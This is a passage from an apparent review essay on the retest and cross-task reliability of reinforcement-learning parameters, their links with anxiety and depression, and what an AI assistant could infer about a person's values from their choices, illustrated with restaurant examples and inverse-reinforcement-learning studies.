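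In Eckstein and colleagues' study, the learning rate after misses probably depended on the task in this way. In the key task, a miss always means that the player pressed the wrong key and should try another. In the box task, even the right box is empty a quarter of the time. Suppose the boxes have a 5 per cent chance of swapping before each trial. If a player finds a coin and then an empty box, the chance that the box is now the wrong one is only 17 per cent. After a second empty box, it rises to about 51 per cent. A good player should therefore ignore a single miss in the box task but act on it immediately in the key task.

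Players who did better followed this pattern, with a lower learning rate after misses in the box task and a higher one in the key task. This would explain why the coefficient between the two tasks was slightly negative (−.12, just short of significance). It also explains some of the contradictory findings about age that prompted the study. In the box task, the learning rate after misses fell through childhood to its lowest point at about 13 to 15, while in the key task it rose into early adulthood. Two teams that each used only one of these tasks could have reached opposite conclusions about how learning develops.

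But adapting to the task can't explain everything. In the box task, players aged 13 to 15 had the most suitable learning rates, whereas in the other two tasks learning rates became more suitable with age. If people simply got better at matching their learning rate to the task as they grew up, all three tasks should have shown the same trend.

### Could the rule be the trait?

If people adjust their learning rates to the task, the lasting difference between them may be in how they adjust. For Anna and Ben, the trait would be how quickly they expect the world to change, and for Cara, how little she responds to change. A researcher can't identify either trait from one learning rate on one task, and so has to vary the conditions and measure how each person's learning rate changes.

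*Absence of Systematic Effects of Internalizing Psychopathology on Learning Under Uncertainty* reports such measurements from eight experiments with 820 people. The main game works like the bucket game, with a predator in place of the particle. Its direction of attack occasionally jumps. Players place a flame where they expect the next attack and hear a scream if they guess wrong.

The researchers split each person's learning into a fixed part and an adaptive part. The fixed part is the share of every prediction error that the person corrects, regardless of the error's size. The adaptive part is the extra correction the person makes when an ideal learner would suspect a jump or still be unsure of the direction. Most people showed some of both. When the researchers compared two halves of the same person's trials, reliability was .81 for the fixed part and .60 for the adaptive part.

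In one of the experiments, 179 people also played a reversal task with a stable phase and a phase in which the better option changed every 20 trials. On average, people learned faster in the changeable phase, as they should. But each person's adjustment had a reliability of only .14, compared with .50 for their overall learning rate. The adjustment is a difference score, so it has the same weakness as the slowing in the flanker task.

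The rule may well be more stable than the learning rate it produces, but a choice task of ordinary length can hardly measure it. Correlating the 179 people's adjustment in the two games would test the idea directly. But with reliabilities of .60 and .14, the correlation could not be much higher than .29 (the square root of their product), even if everyone followed exactly the same rule in both games. A similar measure, Guitart-Masip and colleagues' parameter for how often players expect the target to change, was not very stable even over three days.

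### Smaller changes to the task

People look more consistent when only part of the task changes. In *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding of prediction errors*, Szlak, Aberg and Paz (2021) had 77 people play a bandit task in nine conditions of 50 trials each, and analysed data from 71 of these people. The better option paid off 65, 75 or 85 per cent of the time, and the stakes were a gain of one point, a gain of three, or a loss of one.

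Their model updates the probability of choosing each option directly, without a β. It has a learning rate and a parameter, λ, that sets how much the player ignores bad outcomes. A player with λ = 1 ignores them completely and ends up always choosing the better option. A player with λ = 0 learns equally from good and bad outcomes and ends up "probability matching", which means choosing an option 75 per cent of the time if it pays off 75 per cent of the time.

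To see whether people used the same strategy throughout, Szlak and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a set of questionnaire items are with one another. Alpha was .80 for the nine values of λ, and they concluded that the strategy is "trait-like".

Cronbach's alpha describes the average of all nine conditions, so it can be high even when the individual conditions agree only weakly. If r is the typical correlation between two conditions,

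alpha = 9r / (1 + 8r)

An alpha of .80 then corresponds to an r of about .30. This is only slightly higher than Eckstein and colleagues' best results for different tasks, even though only the odds and stakes changed here. But each estimate came from 50 choices fitted by maximum likelihood, so noise probably hid much of the true consistency.

Some people may also have done well in every condition simply because they paid more attention. People's general tendency on λ correlated .67 with the share of correct choices they made, so it is hard to tell a lasting way of learning from consistent effort or skill.

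Huang, Xu and Wilson (2026), in *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior*, kept the task's rules the same and changed only the movements. Ninety students played a reversal task twice, for 160 trials each time. In one version they reached for computers placed side by side, and in the other they walked between computers set apart.

People who often repeated a winning choice in one version of the task tended to do so in the other. The correlation was .59 or .68, depending on which version came first. For repeating a losing choice, the correlations were .67 and .48. The weight people gave to their latest win correlated at about .6 between versions. These measures are simple scores rather than fitted learning rates.

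The averages shifted, however. People who walked first repeated their choices more often when seated than when walking, while people who sat first showed no significant difference. Among people with the same repetition rate while walking, the rate while seated was about 11 percentage points higher for those who had walked first. Vrizzi and colleagues had found the opposite pattern over five months, as averages stayed steady but individuals' rankings changed.

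Huang and colleagues attribute the shift to what people had been doing beforehand, and warn that it could push a patient across a diagnostic threshold. Ordinary practice could also produce this pattern. If people repeat their choices more in the second half of any session, and a little less when they have to walk, the two effects would add up for those who walked first and roughly cancel out for those who sat first. Testing a group on the same version twice would show how much of the shift comes from practice. The warning applies to any fixed threshold, whichever explanation is right.

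### What the tasks have in common

Researchers can also look for a general tendency across many tasks. Eckstein and colleagues combined their 15 parameters with 39 other measures, such as accuracy and response time, and looked for the patterns that explained most of the variation between people.

The first pattern explained 25 per cent of the variation and separated engaged, accurate players from slow or inattentive ones. Low choice noise, little forgetting and a high learning rate after wins went with good performance in every task. The next two patterns, which explained 9 and 6 per cent, reflected differences between the tasks. The clearest link across tasks was therefore how well people played, which is less specific than how fast they learned.

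Eckstein and colleagues compare this first pattern to "decision acuity", a factor that Moutoussis and colleagues found in 32 decision-making measures from 830 young people. Like the first pattern, decision acuity separated good decision-makers from poor ones. It was distinct from IQ and predicted aspects of mental health, so a general factor like this can be useful even though it isn't a learning rate.

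Exploration may also carry over between tasks. Witte and colleagues concluded from their three bandit tasks that exploration can be measured across tasks, although they found no link between it and personality.

Measuring a general tendency would take many tasks. If estimates from different tasks typically correlate at .20, an average over three tasks has a reliability of .43 as a measure of what the tasks share. Reaching .80 would take 16 tasks.

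### Choosing models that carry over

Estimates carry over poorly from one task to another, perhaps partly because researchers choose the model that best fits a single task. Such a model can fit well because it captures habits that people show only in that task.

Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008), in *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, proposed a stricter test. They estimated a person's parameters in some tasks and used them to predict that person's choices in a new one. Mkrtchian and colleagues later applied the same logic to two sessions of a single task.

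A model that fits the data better can still generalise poorly. Yechiam and Busemeyer found this for a model with a "decay-reinforcement" rule, in which the values of all options fade and the chosen one gains from the latest payoff. Its parameters were also inconsistent within individuals. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (2008) similarly compares eight models, using each person's parameters from one gambling task to predict their choices in another.

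Eckstein and colleagues chose their models by how well they described each task separately. Models chosen for how well they predict behaviour in other tasks might have produced more consistent parameters from the same choices. But no choice of model will make people behave the same way in tasks that reward different behaviour. In both the box and key tasks of their study, players with a high learning rate after misses were less likely to repeat a losing choice, but the players who avoided repeating losing choices in one task were not the ones who did so in the other.

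### Links with anxiety and depression

If a learning rate describes the person and not just the task, it should also relate to traits or symptoms measured outside the task. Researchers have looked mostly at anxiety and depression. One theory is that anxious people learn too much from bad outcomes, and another is that they fail to adjust how fast they learn when their environment becomes less stable.

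*Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* supports the second theory. In two experiments, people who scored high on a factor common to anxiety and depression adjusted their learning less to volatility. Earlier studies of anxiety and learning often had small samples, and their results conflict.

The eight experiments, with 820 people, tested both theories on a larger scale. Participants completed questionnaires, and the researchers separated what anxiety and depression share from what is specific to each. The table shows the results for the shared factor in the main analysis of the predator game, which combined data from 563 people in four experiments. The last column shows how many times more likely the data are if there is no link than if there is one.

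| Measure | Correlation with the shared factor | Evidence for no link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average learning rate | −.04 | 13 |
| Fixed part of learning | .003 | 21 |
| Adaptive part of learning | −.04 | 13 |

With a sample this large, the correlation for the adaptive part is unlikely to be stronger than about −.12, or about −.17 if we correct for measurement noise and assume the questionnaires have a reliability of .90. The game seems to have worked, because players adjusted sensibly to jumps and many reported feeling anxious. A smaller laboratory experiment that used electric shocks as well as screams also found no link.

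The reversal task showed no link between symptoms and learning rates either, but this is much weaker evidence. Because the reliability of people's adjustment was only .14, a true correlation of .30 with symptoms would appear as about .11, which would usually go undetected in a study of 179 people. People with more symptoms made less noisy choices in this task, though they did not perform significantly better or worse.

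*Transdiagnostic latent factors dissociating depression and anxiety through reinforcement learning* reports a contrary result. In two experiments, with 190 and 361 people, those with more depressive traits had lower learning rates and those with more anxious traits had higher ones. If this is right, the two links could cancel out in a score that combines anxiety and depression. But *Absence of Systematic Effects of Internalizing Psychopathology on Learning Under Uncertainty* also reports no link between learning and the separate anxiety and depression factors.

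Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. The predator game shows directly what players expect, whereas in a choice task researchers have to infer it, so a real difference in choice noise could look like a difference in learning rate. Researchers could test this by giving the same people both kinds of task and checking whether the link with depression appears only when learning is inferred from choices.

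The eight experiments did not include patients, so there could still be a link between learning rates and symptoms in people with a diagnosed disorder. Learning rates could also be traits without such a link, since people could differ in how they learn for reasons unrelated to anxiety or depression.

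## What an assistant could infer about a person's values from these parameters

In a bandit task, the researcher knows what reward each option gives and uses the player's choices to estimate how they learn. An assistant that recommends restaurants can see where someone eats, but not how much they enjoy each meal. To infer their enjoyment from their choices, it has to assume something about how they learn.

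### A restaurant visited once

Suppose every meal at restaurant A is worth 1.0 to a diner and every meal at restaurant B is worth 0.8. The diner has eaten at A once and at B ten times. They have a learning rate of 0.2 and a β of 5, and both expected values started at zero.

After one visit, the diner's expected value for A is 0.2 × 1.0, or 0.20. After ten visits, their expected value for B is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 0.71. The gap is 0.51, so they pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(5 × 0.51)), or about 7 per cent, even though they would enjoy A more.

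An assistant that knows this 7 per cent, the number of visits, the diner's β and the value of B can work out that the expected value of A is 0.51 below that of B. If it assumes a learning rate of 0.9, it puts the expected value of B at 0.80, which leaves 0.29 for A. At that rate, one visit would have taken the diner nine-tenths of the way to A's real value, so the assistant infers that A is worth 0.29/0.9, or 0.32. With the correct learning rate of 0.2, it would put the expected value of A at 0.20 and infer that A is worth 0.20/0.2, or 1.0.

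| Assumed learning rate | Inferred value of A | Restaurant ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .1 | 0.07 | B |
| .2 (correct) | 1.00 | A |
| .3 | 0.88 | A |
| .5 | 0.57 | B |
| .9 | 0.32 | B |
| 1 | 0.29 | B |

The assistant ranks the restaurants correctly if it assumes any learning rate between about .14 and .34, so a rough estimate is good enough. But an estimate from a different kind of task may fall outside that range. In Eckstein and colleagues' three tasks, the average learning rates after wins were .22, .77 and .07, and only the first would give the correct ranking.

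A real assistant would also have less information than this one. It would have only a short list of choices, nearly all of them B, and would have to estimate the 7 per cent from them as well.

### What more visits can fix

In the next table, the diner's true learning rate stays at .2 and the number of visits varies. The last two columns show what the assistant would infer if it assumed a slightly wrong learning rate or a very wrong one.

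| Visits to A | Visits to B | Diner picks A | Inferred value of A, assuming .3 | Inferred value of A, assuming .9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 10 | 24% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 10 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 71% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 30 | 73% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once the diner knows both restaurants well, their expectations are close to the real values, and how quickly they learned hardly matters. An assistant therefore needs the learning rate mainly for things a person has barely tried, which are unfortunately also the things people most need advice about.

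If a person learns at different speeds from good and bad outcomes, more experience won't stop an assistant from misjudging what they value. Suppose good meals are worth 1 to a diner and bad ones 0, and the diner's learning rate is 0.1 after good meals and 0.3 after bad ones. They will expect only about 0.57 from a restaurant that is good 80 per cent of the time, however many times they visit, and will tend to avoid it in favour of a restaurant where every meal is worth 0.7. An assistant that assumes a single learning rate would wrongly conclude that the diner enjoys the first restaurant less than the second.

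### Errors in the inverse temperature

A wrong β matters less when the person knows both options well. A diner who has been to restaurants A and B 30 times each picks A 73 per cent of the time. With the correct β of 5, the assistant infers that A is worth 0.20 more than B. If it assumes a β of 2.5, it infers a gap of 0.40, and if it assumes 10, a gap of 0.10. Both errors change the inferred strength of the preference, but the assistant still ranks A first.

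When the diner has visited A only once, a wrong β can also reverse the inferred order of the real values. If the assistant knows the learning rate but takes β to be 4 instead of 5, it estimates the expected value of A as 0.07 instead of 0.20. Dividing by the learning rate of .2 multiplies that error by five, so the inferred value of A drops from 1.0 to 0.36. With any β below about 4.6, the assistant would rank B above A. A wrong β never changes the inferred order of a person's expectations, but that order matches the order of the real values only when the person has had similar experience of both options.

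An assistant needs to know how strong a person's preferences are when it trades one kind of thing against another. Suppose someone chooses restaurants consistently and films carelessly. If the assistant uses the same β for both, it will conclude that they care less about which film they see, and it might spend their evening's budget on dinner. More data won't show whether they care less about films or just choose them less carefully, because the assistant can estimate only the product of β and outcome sensitivity from choices.

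### How much a retest correlation improves a prediction

An assistant that has measured someone's learning rate once can use that estimate to predict the next one. If estimates from the two sessions correlate at r and follow a bell curve, the typical error of the best prediction is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation between people. Compared with predicting the group average for everyone, this error is 2.5 per cent smaller when r is .22 and 20 per cent smaller when r is .60. To halve the error, r would have to be about .87.

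These figures assume that the assistant shrinks the first estimate towards the group average. If it stores the estimate without shrinking it, the typical error is √(2(1 − r)) standard deviations, which is larger than the group average's error whenever r is below .5. The table treats ICCs from earlier studies as correlations and sets the group average's error at 100.

| Measure | Retest correlation | Error, stored as it stands | Error, shrunk towards the group |
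| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rates in Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task | .22 | 125 | 98 |
| β in the same task | .42 | 108 | 91 |
| Reward learning rate in Mkrtchian and colleagues' bandit task | .60 | 89 | 80 |
| Learning rate in the bucket game (middle of the reported range) | .78 | 66 | 63 |

Suppose learning rates average .30 in the group, with a standard deviation of .15, and one person scores .60. With a retest correlation of .22, the best prediction for their next session is .37, give or take .15. With a retest correlation of .60, the best prediction is .48, give or take .12. In both cases, an assistant that kept using .60 would usually overestimate the person's next score.

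An assistant would be trying to infer the person's true learning rate rather than the next estimate, which contains measurement noise of its own. If all the instability is noise, one session is more useful than it appears from these figures. It would narrow the range for the true value by 12 per cent at a reliability of .22, and by 37 per cent at .60. If people's true learning rates also change, the gain is smaller.

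In Mkrtchian and colleagues' test, people's own parameters did not predict their later choices significantly better than the group average did, so even the higher of these reliabilities may not help much in practice. Parameters help even less on a new task, since the cross-task coefficients of .13 to .23 for learning rates after wins would narrow a prediction by only 1 to 3 per cent.

### Three policies for an assistant

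An assistant could measure someone's learning rate once and store it for later use. This is reasonable if the measure is reliable and the new setting closely resembles the old one, though the assistant should still shrink the estimate toward the group average and keep track of its uncertainty. If the estimate comes from a bandit task with typical reliability and the new setting differs from the old one, the stored value adds almost no information beyond the group average.

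**The assistant could use the group average and account for its uncertainty** by considering the whole range of learning rates found in similar people. Suppose it thinks the diner's rate is equally likely to be .1, .2, .3 or .5. Restaurant A could then be worth 0.07, 1.00, 0.88 or 0.57. Two of these values put A above B and two put it below, so the assistant doesn't know which is better and shouldn't drop A from its suggestions.

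The assistant could suggest going back to A. After ten visits to each restaurant, the same four learning rates give values between 0.98 and 1.07, and all four rank A first, so the assistant gets the right answer without knowing the diner's learning rate.

After five more visits to A, a diner with a learning rate of 0.2 would prefer it without any help. If A is worth only 0.32, the diner loses a total of 2.4 over those five meals compared with eating at B. If A is worth 1.0, the diner gains 0.2 on each of them and on every later meal. If both cases are equally likely, the expected gain equals the expected loss after seven further meals. That risk is reasonable for finding a good restaurant, but the same approach would be a poor way to choose a career or a medical treatment.

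The assistant can also try to estimate the person's values and learning rate afresh in each new setting, inferring both together from their choices there. After one visit to A, it can't tell a slow learner who would love A from a fast learner who likes it only a little, but further visits let it distinguish the two.

| Visits to A (ten to B) | Slow learner picks A (α = .2, A worth 1.0) | Fast learner picks A (α = .9, A worth 0.32) |
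| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 15% | 8% |
| 3 | 24% | 8% |
| 5 | 45% | 8% |

Either diner would go back to A in only about one in 14 choices. For the slow learner, this rate falls towards one in 20 as they keep eating at B and come to expect more of it. An assistant that only watches could therefore wait a long time for useful evidence.

The assistant could speed up its inference by asking the diner what they expect, as researchers did in the bucket game. But if the diner can say how good the meal at A was, the assistant has the value it was trying to infer and no longer needs the learning rate.

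The second and third policies work well together. The assistant can start with the group's range of learning rates and narrow it as it sees the person's choices in the new setting. A stored estimate could narrow the starting range slightly for a similar task, but it shouldn't replace fresh evidence.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a related approach to estimating values, in which a single system is meant to infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices between pairs of AI-written responses, using what it has learned from a varied population. However, each person in this model has fixed preferences and already knows them, so there is no learning rate to estimate.

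### Why choices alone can't reveal values

AI researchers call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. They usually assume that people choose the best option, or at least choose better options more often. In the restaurant example, this means assuming that the diner already knows what each restaurant is worth to them. That assumption gives the value of 0.29 in the last row of the first table.

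Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They split a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not tell from this what the person wanted.

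Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple explanations of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify their values, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as they do. Another is that they want exactly whatever they do at each moment. A third is that they want the opposite of what they do and always choose the worst option. To rule these out, an assistant needs judgements about what counts as a mistake, which can't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

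The learning rate is part of the planner. The two diners in the last table illustrate the problem, because they have different planners and different values for A but produce the same 7 per cent. More visits can separate them only because the example assumes that everyone follows the same learning rule and differs in one number. The diner who learns faster from bad meals is a harder case. They may underestimate the restaurant and would be happier if they went more often, or a bad meal may really upset them more than a good one pleases them. Their choices might look the same either way, but the assistant should give different advice in each case.

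### Learning the planner from other tasks

One possible solution is to watch people in tasks where their goals are known, learn how they make decisions, and use that to infer their goals in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated decision-makers that collected rewards on a grid. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were too confident or too cautious. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.

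The researchers measured success by how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. Averaged over all simulated decision-makers, the learned planner obtained 89.5 per cent of the maximum, compared with 79.7 per cent when they trained the same network to assume noisy but unbiased choices and 67.0 per cent when they trained it to assume perfect ones. But the neural network itself introduced error. For decision-makers with no bias, the learned planner obtained 86.9 per cent, while an exact model obtained 98.1 per cent.

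An assistant could use a person's learning rate, measured in a bandit task where the rewards are known, to help infer what that person values in everyday life. This works only if people make decisions in the same way in both settings. Shah and colleagues call this assumption "very strong" and suggest that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Eckstein and colleagues' results support this view for learning rates.

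### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a situation much closer to the restaurant example. A person plays a bandit task with four options, each with a fixed but unknown probability of winning. On each of 50 rounds, the person asks for an option, and the assistant either grants the request or picks a different option. The person sees whether the chosen option won, but the assistant sees only the requests.

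The researchers first tested how well the assistant could infer the payoffs from just five choices by simulated people, who each followed one of five learning strategies. When the assistant knew the strategy, the choices always made the true payoffs more plausible to it. When it instead assumed that the person already knew the best option, the choices made the true payoffs less plausible for three of the five strategies, so in those cases it would have done better to ignore the choices.

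They then let assistants trained for one kind of person help a different kind. The table shows how many extra wins the person got over 50 rounds.

| How the person learns | Assistant knows the strategy | Assistant assumes the person already knows what's best | Assistant assumes the person picks the best option so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
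| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours options that look good or uncertain | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

The last column offers some support for using a group-level model. An assistant that assumed one simple learning strategy helped every kind of learner except the near-perfect planner, who didn't need help. But the choice of strategy matters, since an assistant trained for the near-perfect planner made things worse for four of the five kinds of learner, including the planner.

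Chan and colleagues also proved that an assistant can make a person's early mistakes permanent. Suppose the person always asks for the option that has done best so far, and the assistant always picks whatever the person has asked for most often. If the better option happens to do badly early on, neither may ever try it again. In a version where the assistant could act first, it learned to avoid this by trying the options evenly so the person could see how good each was, watching what the person chose, and then sticking with the apparent favourite. An assistant could suggest another visit to restaurant A for the same reason.

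A person who learns well alone isn't always easy to help. People who switch after every loss do fairly badly by themselves, but an assistant can tell from each choice whether the last outcome was a win. With that information, it could bring them almost to the level of the best unassisted player. This suggests that a slow, noisy learner would be harder to assist, because any single choice gives little information about the last outcome. But none of the five strategies in the study is the standard learning model with a learning rate α and β, so the study doesn't show how much harm a given error in α would do.

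### Inferring rewards from improvement

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, tried to infer a learner's rewards from changes in its behaviour. They assumed that the behaviour improves over time, so the changes indicate what the learner is trying to achieve. The observer could sometimes use the recovered reward to outperform the learner it had watched.

Their learners were computer programs, and much of the later work depends on information that nobody has about a person. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees, after each update, the internal settings that determine the learner's choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement by estimating the settings from groups of neighbouring attempts at a task. The method still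 assumes that the observer knows the learning rate and that the rate is small enough for behaviour to change little within each group. Retest studies give little reason to think an assistant could know a person's learning rate.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer without knowing exactly how someone learns. It considers two kinds of learner. The first eventually does almost as well as someone who had chosen the best option all along. An observer can work out which option is best for this learner, but not how much the learner values the others. For example, someone who always picks the same film might love it and dislike everything else, or might enjoy all films equally.

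The second kind keeps making noisy choices, as in the standard model, while their expectations get closer to the real values. An observer can estimate those values by counting how often the person picks each option, taking the logarithm of each share, subtracting the average logarithm and dividing by β. If a diner picks A 73 per cent of the time and B 27 per cent, the logarithms differ by about 1, so with a β of 5, A is worth about 0.2 more than B. The method doesn't use a learning rate, because early mistakes matter less as the choices add up. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely picks one of the options, as with restaurant A.

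The guarantee also requires the person's expectations to settle on the real values. In the standard model, this happens when every meal at a restaurant is equally good. If the quality varies, a fixed learning rate keeps the expectations fluctuating. For a learning rate of .3 and a restaurant that is good 80 per cent of the time, the standard deviation of the expectation would be about .17. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave variable rewards for future work and tested no human data.

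The person's values may also really change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that sees only a person's actions, while the person's preferences may differ from round to round. The person always knows their current preference, and the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. The model therefore excludes the case where someone comes to like a restaurant because the assistant sent them there.

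### Inferring rewards from real people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to human choices in two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people tried to cross a busy road, and in the other, 47 drove along a highway and overtook other cars. The model estimates what each person finds rewarding and how many steps ahead they seem to plan, which can vary with the situation. It doesn't include a learning rate, so it treats each person's way of playing as settled.

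Allowing the planning depth to vary improved predictions. In new situations, the model's top prediction matched the person's action 65 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 72 per cent in the highway task, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method. A simpler method that copied people's actions without estimating any reward did better still, at 69 and 79 per cent, so a method can predict what people will do well without an accurate account of what they want.

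Kim and colleagues trained the model three times on the same data to see whether it would produce the same results for each person. Nobody played again, so this isn't a retest, and any differences between the three sets of results come from randomness in training.

| Quantity estimated for each person | Agreement between training runs, crossing | Agreement between training runs, highway |
| --- | --- | --- |
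| Reward | .80 | .87 |
| How much planning depth varies with the situation | .45 | .71 |
| How planning depth shifts near a vehicle | .53 | .20 |

The rewards were fairly repeatable. The measures of how people plan, which are the closest thing here to a personality trait, were mostly less repeatable. For the highway depth shift, two training runs on identical choices ranked people in barely similar orders. A single run's estimate would probably have an even lower retest correlation, because a second session would add new choices and possibly real changes in how people plan. Averaging the three runs helped, but the averages had an ICC of only .50.

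Parameter recovery looked better. When the researchers simulated people from the fitted models, they recovered the ranking of depth shifts with a correlation of .90 in the crossing task and about .77 in the highway task. However, they kept most of the trained model fixed and re-estimated only the part that selects a planning depth, so this check leaves out much of the variation that made the results differ between training runs.

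The depth shift correlated with impulsivity in the highway task at .29, or .42 after the researchers controlled for people's scores in the game. This link is encouraging, but it is based on the average of three runs and a sample of 47 people. The agreement on rewards also calls for caution, because three runs of a method can agree simply by sharing the same assumptions, and the study had no independent measure of what each person valued.

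### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether an assistant infers real people's values more accurately when given a learning rate and β fitted to those people's choices. No published study seems to have done so, although new work on assistants for people who are still learning is appearing quickly.

Researchers could run such a test with existing methods. Participants would first play an ordinary bandit task to provide their stored parameters. In a second task, each option would pay a different hidden amount to each participant, so the researchers would know its true value to that person but the assistant would not. Three versions of the assistant would be given the same choices. One would use the stored parameters, another would use the range found in the group, and the third would start from that range and update it as the person played. The researchers would then count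 how often each version identified the option that paid that person the most. The second task should include many options that people have tried only once or twice, because all three versions would probably give the same answer for familiar ones.
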